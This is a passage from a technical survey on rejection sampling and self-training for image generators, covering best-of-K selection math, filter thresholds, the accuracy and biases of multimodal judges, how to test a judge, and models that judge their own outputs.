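Best-of-K selection compounds quickly over rounds. The best of K candidates scores below a value s only if all K do, so if a single candidate scores below s with probability F, the best of K does so with probability F^K. If the generator learns the distribution of selected candidates exactly, the best of its next K candidates scores below s with probability (F^K)^K = F^(K²). After n rounds with the same scorer, the exponent is Kⁿ, so the result is the same as taking the best of Kⁿ candidates from the original generator.

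The table below shows the results for K = 8. The last column is based on another result from Beirami and colleagues, that the best of K outputs beats a random output of the original generator with probability at most K/(K + 1).

| Rounds | Equivalent to the best of | Distance from the original, in nats | Half of the outputs come from the original's top | Chance of outscoring an original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
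| 1 | 8 | 1.2 | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 64 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 512 | 5.2 | 0.14% | 99.8% |

Three rounds need 24 candidates per prompt, compared with 512 for the same selection in one step. Sessa and colleagues use this to avoid choosing a large K in advance, by repeating a small selection, such as the best of 2, many times. The table also shows diminishing returns. The third round moves the generator another 2 nats from where it started, but its outputs outscore the original's only 1.3 percentage points more often.

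Under the same assumptions, repeated filtering with a fixed threshold stops changing the model after one round, provided the model learns the filtered data exactly and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same picture. Every output then passes the filter, so further rounds have no effect. Best-of-K has no such stopping point, because one candidate always ranks highest, even when the differences between candidates no longer matter.

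### What selection cannot supply

Both rules multiply probabilities that the generator already assigns, so a picture with a probability of zero stays at zero. Three rounds of best-of-8 can make a picture at most 512 times as likely, so one that the generator draws once in a million attempts would still appear no more than about once in 2,000.

The chance of getting at least one good candidate for a prompt therefore depends heavily on the model's starting success rate on that prompt, p. With K candidates, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For K = 8, it falls from 57% when p is 10% to 8% when p is 1%. At p = 1%, it takes 69 candidates to reach a 50% chance.

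*DreamSync* says that its method is unlikely to improve a generator that almost never matches its prompts. In one example, the prompt asked for the eye of the planet Jupiter, and SDXL drew a human eye. Each round of training added more features of Jupiter, but the generator never produced a picture that fully matched the prompt.

That partial success also shows that the formulas are too pessimistic in treating each prompt separately, because a real generator can apply what it learns from one prompt to another. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on types of game excluded from its training. With 32 attempts per task, the model produced at least one game that launched for 84% of the tasks before self-training and for all of them after two rounds. Before self-training, it had failed all 32 attempts on four tasks. The researchers estimate that it would have needed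 25 to 35 times as many attempts on those four to match the retrained model.

That estimate implies that the earlier model could occasionally have solved those tasks. A model that fails 32 times might still succeed on a later attempt, so the result does not show whether self-training creates new abilities or makes rare successes more common. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues cite Strozzi (2026), who found on a synthetic task that self-training only brought out what the original model could already do.

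A developer can also add candidates that plain sampling would rarely produce. In VisionFoundry, when a picture fails the check, the system can use the image model to edit it until it matches the required statement, changing as little as possible. This widens the range of pictures that pass the filter, but only to include those the editing model can correct.

### Choosing a rule

A stricter threshold usually lowers both t and f, and the share of correct pictures in the kept set rises if f falls by a larger proportion than t. In the frog example, suppose a stricter threshold reduces t from 0.9 to 0.6 and f from 0.2 to 0.05. The share of correct pictures in the kept set rises from 53% to 75%, but the pass rate falls from 34% to 16%. The average number of candidates needed per kept picture is one divided by the pass rate, so it rises from about three to about six.

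The best evidence that a stricter selection rule is worth using comes from code. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues compared their launch test with a lenient one that accepted 887 of 888 games, of which only 73 passed the launch test. With 67 self-generated games in the training data in both cases, the model's success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.6% with the launch test and fell slightly to 8.6% with the lenient one.

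They then varied the errors directly, using programming problems with hidden tests and a 4-billion-parameter model. With the number of training programs fixed, a fully correct set raised the model's success rate by 7.4 percentage points, and a set that was half correct raised it by 3.6. Replacing a quarter of a correct set with wrong programs lowered the success rate by 1.6 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem, and filling the set to the same size from the rest, made no measurable difference. False acceptances therefore did much more harm than false rejections.

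Two details weaken the case for extreme strictness. In one comparison, the strict filter beat a looser one by 3.0 points, but the looser filter kept only programs that passed at least half of the tests and failed at least one. When the researchers let it keep fully correct programs as well, as a real loose threshold would, the lead shrank to 1.0 point. They also cite Gureja and colleagues (2025), who found that with model-written tests, relaxing the requirement to pass all of them recovered valuable training data. This second case is closer to DreamSync, whose questions also came from a language model. A strict threshold is a sensible default for multimodal judges, but these code experiments did not use a multimodal judge.

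Increasing K, the number of candidates per problem, helps mainly when the filter is accurate. In the programming experiment, raising K from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points with the strict filter but made no measurable difference with the filter that kept only partly correct programs. Sessa and colleagues warn that a very large K eventually leads the generator to exploit flaws in the score.

A large K also lets more impossible prompts into the training set. Suppose the generator can never draw seven frogs, and the judge wrongly accepts 1 picture in 31, as in VisionFoundry. If the judge's errors are independent, a batch of 8 pictures has a 23% chance of containing a false acceptance, and a batch of 32 has a 65% chance. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes this effect for math, where more sampling makes a very hard problem more likely to contribute an accepted solution but does not change the chance that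 any one accepted solution is wrong.

The developer must also decide whether to keep every candidate that passes or only one per prompt, as DreamSync does. Keeping only one can make more of the training set incorrect. Suppose there is an easy prompt with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.05, with K = 8 and the judge from the frog example. If the developer keeps every passing candidate, 78% of the training set comes from the easy prompt, and 80% of the set is correct. Keeping one random passing candidate per prompt reduces the easy prompt's share to 53%, but only 61% of the set is then correct. Keeping one per prompt therefore works best with a strict threshold.

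Finally, the judge can choose between candidates instead of scoring each one. A knockout tournament among K candidates gives the same result as best-of-K if the judge's choices are consistent, and a softer selection if they are not. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models people choosing their favourite of K pictures, as Midjourney users do with sets of four. The chance of choosing a picture is proportional to e^score, so a picture that scores one point higher than another beats it 73% of the time. One round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K, and weaker pictures keep some chance of selection. The paper proves that endless repetition still leaves only the highest-scoring outputs.

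A judge that only picks the better of two pictures cannot indicate that both are wrong. For a requirement such as seven frogs, the developer should therefore first discard pictures that fall below a correctness threshold, then compare only the rest.

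## Choosing a judge and measuring its errors

A judge may be good at checking whether a picture meets its prompt but bad at picking the best of several correct pictures, or the reverse. The developer also has to decide how to question the judge, because the same model can give different verdicts when the question's format changes.

### Four judging formats

DreamSync used question answering, which shows the developer which detail failed and judges each candidate independently of the others, so it suits a correctness threshold. But this format checks only the details covered by the questions, so a frog with five legs passes if no question is about legs.

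Recent models answer such questions well. For *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a person labelled 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 pictures from one generator. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.0% of them correctly, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B answered 91.9% correctly. But with 18 questions per picture and independent errors at a rate of 7%, a judge would get all 18 right for only 27% of pictures. A rule that requires every answer to match would therefore reject almost three quarters of the perfect pictures. The rule would still be a good filter, because a picture with one wrong detail would pass only about 2% of the time.

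Real errors probably cluster in difficult pictures, which makes the loss smaller. In *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether pictures reflect world knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 94.5% of questions and 88.1% of whole cases. A second run with the same settings matched people on 91.7% of questions, so a single measurement of a judge can be off by a few points.

A judge can also score each picture, for instance from 1 to 10, using written criteria. This takes one call per picture, and the criteria can cover qualities such as lighting that are hard to split into yes/no questions. But many candidates get the same score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that, on pairs of pictures where people had preferred one, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with them on 64.1% of the pairs when given both pictures together, but on only 22.4% when it scored them separately. Guessing would be right half of the time,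 so most of the shortfall presumably comes from ties.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Showing all eight at once takes one call. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested these formats with one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*. The last two columns below show how much of the possible gain each format captured, where 100% means always finding the best candidate and 0% means choosing at random. HPSv2.1 is a trained preference model. The human ratings come from a separate test with nine pictures per prompt.

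| Format | Calls for 8 pictures | Pick changes when the order changes | Gain by HPSv2.1 | Gain by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each picture alone | 8 | 0% | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| All in one message | 1 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| All in one message, averaged over 8 orders | 8 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 50.8% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
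| All pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6% | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| All pairs, both orders, adding log-odds (Swap-Pair) | 56 | 0% | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, uses the judge's confidence as well as its choice. Suppose the judge gives picture A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 45% when B comes first. Counting votes produces a tie, which happened for 45% of the pairs among people's three favourite pictures. Swap-Pair adds the log-odds instead:

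log(0.70/0.30) + log(0.45/0.55) = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

The sum is positive, so A wins. A constant advantage for the first position cancels because it raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. To pick a winner from the whole batch, Swap-Pair drops any candidate if some rival beats both it and every candidate it beats. It then chooses the candidate with the most wins among the rest.

Even Swap-Pair captured only 38% of the possible gain, as measured by human ratings. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since each picture had just three ratings. Swap-Pair also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Applying a correctness threshold first reduces the number of calls. If three candidates remain, comparing them takes only six calls.

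When a judge sees all the candidates together, adding a clearly worse picture can also change which of the better ones wins. Chang and colleagues added up to fifty different bad pictures to each set, one at a time. Across five judges, the winner depended on the choice of bad picture in 34% to 46% of sets. When the researchers instead added near-identical copies of a single bad picture, the winner varied in only 9% to 18% of sets.

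The remaining format is a trained preference model, which outputs a score without writing an answer. It learns from pairs of outputs that people have compared. *BaseReward* (2025) gives the usual training formula:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. These models are often small and fast, and their fine-grained scores rarely tie, so they suit best-of-K selection. However, the scores reflect the taste of the people who compared the training pairs.

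### How accurate recent judges are

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks and measured how often judges agreed with people. Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Same generator" means that one model made both pictures in a pair, as in rejection sampling.

| Judge | Image generation | Image generation, same generator | Image editing | Image editing, same generator | Visual reasoning |
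|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 68.2 | 65.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 64.5 | 56.6 |

Guessing would score 50%. People agreed with each other on more than 90% of these pairs, partly because Hu and colleagues had removed the pairs that people disagreed about. They had also removed easy pairs, on which nine judges almost always gave the same answer, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary candidates. The drop on pairs from the same generator is more worrying. A judge that mainly recognises which generator is better gets a misleadingly high overall score, because that ability is useless when all the candidates come from one generator.

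Trained preference models did worse on image generation. HPSv3 scored 60.2%, PickScore scored 58.6%, and ImageReward, which DreamSync used as a check, scored 54.0%. Training does help, since the preference model UnifiedReward scored 59.8% and the general model it was built on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 50.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these preference models do poorly because they were trained on images from older generators. A more recent trained judge, *MJ1* (2026), averaged 77.0% over the four tasks, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%, although only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time.

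*VL-RewardBench* (2024) has 1,250 cases for testing judges of written answers about pictures. GPT-4o scored 62.4% on it and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.5%. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a trained preference model with 7 billion parameters, reached 65.8%, or 70.0% when each category counts equally. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is the predecessor of the benchmark in the table. The best judges of the time scored 72% on it, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety.

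Judges do much better when they only have to say what is in a picture. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts questions about the content of generated images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 91.0% correctly, Qwen3-VL-32B 90.0%, and the best of five experts 80.6%. This test is too different from ranking tests for a direct comparison, but a developer can probably trust a good judge more to check details than to rank similar pictures.

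Averages also hide differences between prompts. In the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), judges' accuracy on image generation ranged from 47% to 66% for one source of prompts and from 48% to 78.5% for another. Asking a judge repeatedly helps little, because most of its errors recur. Hu and colleagues found that taking the majority of nine verdicts improved GPT and Gemini models by about one percentage point and Qwen3-VL models not at all.

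Judges that score higher on this benchmark tend to select better candidates. When seven judges each picked the best of eight candidates, the correlation between the quality of their picks and their benchmark accuracy was above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, selection raised the image generator FLUX's score on a separate test from 73% to 79%.

### Judges compared by the generators they train

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, tested judges on pairs of pictures and then used the judges' feedback to train generators. One picture in each pair was better because it matched the prompt, was harmless, or lacked the other's distortion or blur. To measure bias, they showed each judge pictures of people who varied in features such as age, race and gender, and asked how likely each person was to have a certain occupation or education. They counted how often two such pictures got nearly the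 same rating.

They then fine-tuned six copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DPO, each on one judge's preferences, and people ranked the resulting pictures from 1 (best) to 6. The first four columns are percentages, and ties count as errors in the first three.

| Judge | Alignment | Safety | Quality | Equal ratings across groups | Human rank: alignment | Human rank: safety | Human rank: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
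| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 35.3 | 97.6 | 65.8 | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4V | 66.1 | 26.5 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 | 13.1 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 57.7 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 55.3 | 6.3 | 66.3 | 25.4 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 | 18.8 | 67.3 | 55.0 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was the best judge on average and that the human rankings broadly confirm the benchmark, but the two match only loosely. HPSv2.1, a small preference model, had the lowest alignment accuracy of the six, yet people ranked its generator first for alignment. Gemini Ultra scored only 13.1% on safety but produced the safest generator.

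Ties explain much of this. With ties excluded, Gemini Ultra was right on 95.1% of the safety pairs, and HPSv2.1 was right on 70.1% of the alignment pairs. Preference training can learn from the untied pairs alone, but a threshold filter can't, because a judge that gives a harmful picture the same score as a harmless one will either accept both or reject both. The accuracy figures that include ties are therefore more relevant to a developer who plans to filter.

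These models are long out of date, but the study also shows that the rating scale can affect a judge's accuracy. Claude 3 Opus's alignment accuracy was 45.5% on a 0–5 scale and 57.1% on a 0–10 scale, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

### Errors that recur

The order in which a judge sees the candidates has one of the largest effects on its verdicts. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026), swapping the two edited images in a pair reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. In the study by Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image in 62.5% of comparisons. An older judge, InternVL-Chat 1.5, was right on 75.8% of MJ-Bench's alignment pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Its score of 55.3% in the table above is the average of the two.

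A judge may also answer from the text it has read instead of from the picture. For example, a prompt that asks for seven frogs could suggest the answer "seven". A developer can reduce this risk by asking how many frogs there are without showing the judge the prompt. Pan and colleagues hid the task from the model that described their screenshots for this reason. Huang and colleagues measured a related effect by falsely telling five judges that most other evaluators liked an edit, and all five gave higher ratings. Kimi K2.5's ratings changed by about half a point out of ten, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points when the input stayed the same.

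Even strong models differ in how well they count, and a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a judge can count accurately. On the number questions from Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B scored about 92% and the human experts 88%. GPT-5.2 scored only 77% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 73%, although both answered about 87% of all the content questions correctly. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 26 number questions, so one answer changes a score by nearly four points.

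In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson tested how well people and multimodal models could judge whether two household objects were in the positions a prompt described. People were right 99% of the time, GPT-4o 75.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.0%. A small model fine-tuned on this task reached 91.2%, so a developer with many spatial prompts could train a specialised judge. The general models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

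The same study found that judges could barely detect impossible anatomy. The researchers rendered human bodies, half of them with joints bent in ways no real body allows. People sorted them correctly 78.2% of the time and GPT-4o 51.6%, about the same as guessing. The models often called ordinary poses such as running or kicking a ball impossible. Having them estimate the joint angles first did not help, and the best fine-tuned model was correct only 57.6% of the time.

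GPT-4o's score of 97.6% for quality on MJ-Bench seems to contradict this, but MJ-Bench showed it a good and a damaged picture side by side, and some of the damage was plain blur. Parthasarathy and colleagues showed it one body at a time, which is closer to what a threshold filter does. A judge that can tell which of two frogs is deformed may still accept the deformed frog when shown it alone.

Irrelevant features of a picture can also affect its score. Huang and colleagues added a small sticker, unrelated to the instruction, to edited images. Qwen3.5's ratings for following the instruction changed by 1.1 points out of ten, compared with a normal variation of about 0.2. Raising the colour saturation changed the ratings by barely more than the normal variation. When judging written reasoning, models tend to favour answers that include images. Hu and colleagues tested pairs in which only one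 answer had an image. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.2% of pairs when people preferred the answer with the image, but on only 38.9% when they preferred the text-only answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 17.9 percentage points.

Demographic bias is harder to interpret, because a test for it is informative only alongside a test of whether the judge notices differences that matter. In the MJ-Bench bias test, PickScore gave nearly equal ratings to only 31.0% of the pairs of people, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most even-handed judge, did so for 83.7%. But LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on only 50.8% of the alignment pairs it did not score as ties, so it may have looked fair because it could hardly tell pictures apart.

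### Preference for a model's own outputs

Models often score their own outputs highly, but this doesn't prove bias, because those outputs may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) introduces Philautia-Eval, a method for separating preference from quality.

They had 12 vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs, which gave 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. This produced 1,296,000 scores. Averaging over the photographs gives a table for each setting, with one row for each model as author and one column for each model as judge. Koyama and colleagues standardised the table in two steps:

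step 1: adjusted score = (average score − column mean) / column standard deviation

step 2: preference = (adjusted score − row mean) / row standard deviation

The first step removes differences between strict and lenient judges. The second removes differences in caption quality, because if every judge rates GPT-4o's captions highly, the mean of GPT-4o's row is also high, and subtracting it cancels the effect. The remaining values show whether one judge rates an author more highly than the other judges do. A model's value for its own captions is its self-preference score. A score of 2 means that the model rates its own captions two standard deviations above the average rating they receive.

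All 12 models had positive self-preference scores in both settings. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. Without reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, so almost all the disagreement about InternVL's captions came from InternVL itself. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges scored the caption below average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

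Reference captions did not reliably solve the problem. They lowered GPT-4o's score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

The self-preference scores show how unusual a judge's opinion is, not how many points it adds, so a tiny difference can look large when the other judges nearly agree. A single extreme judge can have the opposite effect by widening the spread of ratings. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions so low that leaving LLaVA-1.5 out of the calculation raised Qwen's self-preference score from 0.49 to 0.93.

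The judges also favoured related models. Among four models built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 preferences for one another were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30, perhaps because they reuse some of its components and training data. Judging with a different model from the same family therefore only partly solves the problem.

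Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for text alone in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from the same model family as the answers gave them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. This may be partly because judges favour text that is predictable to them. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Philautia-Eval covers only captions, and Koyama and colleagues note that their findings do not directly extend to other tasks. Predictable wording can't explain why a separate judge model that only writes text would prefer some pictures to others. A similar effect is more plausible when one model both draws and judges the pictures, and a developer can check for it by applying the same two-step calculation to scores for pictures from several generators.

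To reduce self-preference, Koyama and colleagues combined several judges, choosing the members and their weights to fit human ratings of captions. GPT-4o alone had a self-preference score of 1.08, while a panel of five models scored 0.15. The panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o on one benchmark (a rank correlation of 56.4 against 56.1, where 100 is perfect agreement) but worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). A panel of three, GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B, had a self-preference score of 0.45 and agreed with people better than GPT-4o on both benchmarks. For many developers the smaller panel would be the better choice, since every extra judge means another model call for each candidate.

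### Testing a judge before training

Published benchmarks use other generators and prompts, so a developer needs to test the judge on mistakes made by the generator being trained. The developer first samples a few hundred candidates from the training prompts, using the same settings as the planned run. At least two people label each candidate without seeing the judge's verdict and record the type of any error. The judge then scores the same candidates, using the exact judge prompt and selection rule planned for the run.

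The developer then calculates the acceptance rate separately for each type of error. In this invented example, the developer has labelled 400 frog pictures.

| Label | Pictures | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 90 | 90% | 25% | 46% |
| Wrong number of frogs | 200 | 40 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Frogs in the wrong place | 60 | 30 | 50% | 15% | 15% |
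| Deformed frogs | 40 | 36 | 90% | 10% | 18% |

The filter nearly doubles the share of correct pictures in the training data, but it also nearly doubles the share of deformed frogs, because it accepts them as readily as correct ones. An overall accuracy figure would not show that the filter misses this type of error.

Measuring rare errors takes more labels. If the judge accepts none of 40 pictures of deformed frogs, its true acceptance rate for such pictures could still be about 7%. To test counting, the developer can easily create extra cases by pairing a correct picture of seven frogs with a prompt that asks for eight. These cases should only supplement the generator's own errors, which may be harder to spot.

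If the judge compares candidates, the developer should show it pairs from the same generator in both orders and count how often the verdict reverses. Repeating some calls unchanged shows how many of those reversals are random. For question answering, the developer can also run the questions with a blank image. If the judge still gives most of the expected answers, they follow from the wording of the questions, and the judge may not be using the image.

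If the test shows that the judge misses a type of error, the developer can add a question about it, bring in a second judge or use an outside check. The developer must then test the revised judge on a fresh labelled sample, because wording adjusted to fit the first sample may not work on new pictures.

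## When the model judges its own outputs

The cheapest judge is often the generator itself. Unified multimodal models, such as BAGEL, can both draw pictures and answer questions about them. Supporters of self-judging argue that such a model often recognises an error in a picture even though it keeps making that error when it draws. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), who built UniCorn, compare this to conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but struggle to repeat it. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OSPO*, give a reason to expect it: these models have quickly become better at reading images, so their reading is now generally more reliable than their drawing.

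With self-judging, developers also don't have to upgrade an outside judge as generators improve. But the argument about reading and drawing doesn't hold for every task. In the comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues, BAGEL did better in words than in pictures on world knowledge, but worse in words than in pictures on image editing.

### Do a model's own scores contain any information?

*SILMM*, by Qu, Li and colleagues, was among the first papers to have models improve their own image generation this way. The model writes a prompt, draws 30 pictures for it, and splits the prompt into yes/no questions, such as whether there is a yellow butterfly. It then answers the questions about each picture. A picture's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions. If there are two questions and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on one and 60% on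 the other, the picture scores (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

The model then trains with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring pictures, so this is preference training rather than rejection sampling. The study is still useful because it includes a control that DreamSync lacked, which is training on randomly scored pictures. The table shows the results for the model DreamLLM. The first two columns come from a test of prompts that combine several objects, and DPG-Bench tests long, detailed prompts.

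| How the pictures were scored | Colour, shape and texture | Layout | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.9 | 23.7 | 53.9 |
| Random scores | 23.4 | 24.8 | 53.9 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 25.4 | 23.5 | 54.7 |
| Probability of "yes" minus "no" | 34.9 | 25.5 | 61.0 |

Random scores gave almost no improvement, so the model's own scores must contain information about its pictures. Most of that information was in the probabilities. Counting "yes" answers helped little, perhaps because a few yes/no questions leave many pictures tied.

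The scores helped much less with layout, where they beat random scores by only 0.7 points. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because the model draws few good layouts to choose from and has trouble understanding layouts.

Plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures, as in rejection sampling, raised the first score only from 22.9 to 23.3 at best, while preference training raised it to 34.9. This comparison may not apply to other generators, because DreamLLM passes a fixed block of numbers to its image decoder, which required unusual training formulas. The gains shrank over the study's three rounds.

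Oh and colleagues later used the same procedure to make 16,000 training pairs with another model, Janus-Pro-7B. When they examined the results, they found that in a substantial share of pairs, the two pictures matched the prompt about equally well or the model had marked the better one as worse. So self-scores can be useful on average even when many individual judgments are wrong.

### UniCorn: one model in three roles

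Han and colleagues used BAGEL to write the prompts, generate the images and judge them. It wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including spatial arrangements, written text, portraits and counting. To keep the prompts varied, the researchers regularly replaced the examples BAGEL saw with prompts from its growing collection.

BAGEL drew eight pictures for each prompt, with different random starting noise and different settings for how closely to follow the text. It then scored each picture from 0 to 10, explaining its reasoning first. The criteria depended on the category, and for counting they covered whether the number was exact and whether the objects were distinct. The highest-scoring picture went into the training set (best-of-K selection) if it scored at least 7. Otherwise, the prompt was dropped.

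The training set contained about 5,000 of these pictures, as many as there were prompts. Either nearly every prompt had at least one picture that BAGEL scored 7 or higher, or some prompts supplied several pictures. In the first case, the threshold filtered out very little.

Han and colleagues also turned the rest of the process into training examples. In 5,000 caption examples, the model receives a selected picture and must produce its prompt. In 3,000 judgement examples, it must reproduce its own assessment and score. In 1,000 reflection examples, it receives a prompt, a low-scoring picture and the assessment of that picture, and must produce the high-scoring one. Training on all of this took about seven hours on eight GPUs.

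| Test | BAGEL | UniCorn |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, objects and their properties | 78 | 82 |
| TIIF, short prompts | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| DPG-Bench, long prompts | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| WISE, world knowledge | 50 | 55 |
| T2I-CompBench, combinations of objects | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, numbers only | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| OneIG, written text only | 24.4 | 46.8 |

GenEval checks images with an object detector, so the gain there does not depend on BAGEL's judgment of its own outputs. Most of the gain came from placing objects correctly (50 to 61) and giving each object the right colour (60 to 73). The large gain in text rendering fits the argument for self-judging well, since a model that can read a sign can detect a misspelling that it would have trouble avoiding. However, OneIG's diversity score fell from 0.251 to 0.203.

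Scores rose on both number tests, yet Han and colleagues list counting and negation as failures. One example prompt asked for four deer, four apples, two desks, three ducks and two horses, and another described a bed without a cat. They say the model cannot supervise itself effectively on such tasks, which one would expect given BAGEL's poor counting in words.

### What the selected pictures contributed

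Han and colleagues also trained BAGEL on parts of the data. MME-P and MMBench test how well a model understands pictures.

| Training data | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, real-world prompts | MME-P | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 70.7 | 1685 | 84.6 |
| Selected pictures only | 72.3 | 74.0 | 311 | 24.3 |
| Captions, judgements and reflections only | 73.4 | 72.3 | 1669 | 84.2 |
| Everything | 74.7 | 78.4 | 1660 | 84.1 |

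Training on only the selected pictures slightly improved the model's image generation but ruined its ability to understand images. Its MMBench score fell to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions. This might not matter to a developer who only wants an image generator and uses a separate judge, but a model that judges its own outputs would no longer be a usable judge in the next round.

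Han and colleagues attribute the collapse to training only on text-to-picture examples, which teach the model nothing about going from picture to text. That explains why understanding would not improve, but a loss this large looks more like ordinary forgetting, in which training on one task overwrites what the model learned for another. Pictures chosen by an outside judge might have caused the same loss. A developer could try mixing ordinary questions about images into the training data, which would be simpler than adding UniCorn's three extra kinds of example.

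The breakdown also shows that UniCorn's results do not measure rejection sampling alone. On short prompts, the selected pictures alone added 1.3 points, and the other examples alone added 2.4. The two sets partly overlap, though, because the reflection examples also train the model to draw selected pictures.

The caption examples add another risk because they treat the prompt as a true description of the selected picture. If BAGEL accepts a picture of eight frogs for a prompt that asks for seven, the caption example trains it to describe eight frogs as seven. One false acceptance can therefore make BAGEL worse at both drawing and judging.

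UniCycle, a test that the same researchers designed, would not detect this problem. The model draws a picture from a prompt and answers questions about the picture, and another model compares the answers with the prompt. If the prompt asked for seven frogs, a model that drew eight and reported seven would pass. On this test, the share of prompts with every answer correct rose from 36.6% to 46.5%.

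### Would a stronger judge have helped?

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment, using Qwen3-VL-235B to construct the training data. BAGEL then scored 74.4 on TIIF, compared with 73.8 when it had supervised itself, and 44.9 on OneIG, compared with 42.6. It scored lower on WISE (54 against 55) and UniCycle (40.0 against 46.5). The researchers conclude that the larger model is not worth its cost.

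For a single round, that may be right. But the larger model changed the prompts as well as the judging, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the judge. The results may also have been similar because the choice of pictures mattered little in this set-up. Training on randomly chosen pictures, as in SILMM, would have tested that.

UniCorn ran for only one round, so it provides no evidence about whether errors accumulate across rounds. Its understanding of images did not improve. Further rounds might add little, as in the math experiments by Song and colleagues, where self-judging added almost nothing after two or three rounds.

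### A better model can be a worse judge

How well self-judging works also depends on the model, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it judges itself. In *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models created harder versions of their own training pictures. Given a picture, a question and the known answer, the model rewrote a description of the picture to make the question harder without changing the answer. A separate image generator then drew the new picture. Some of the new pictures lost the detail that the answer depended on, so the researchers needed a filter.

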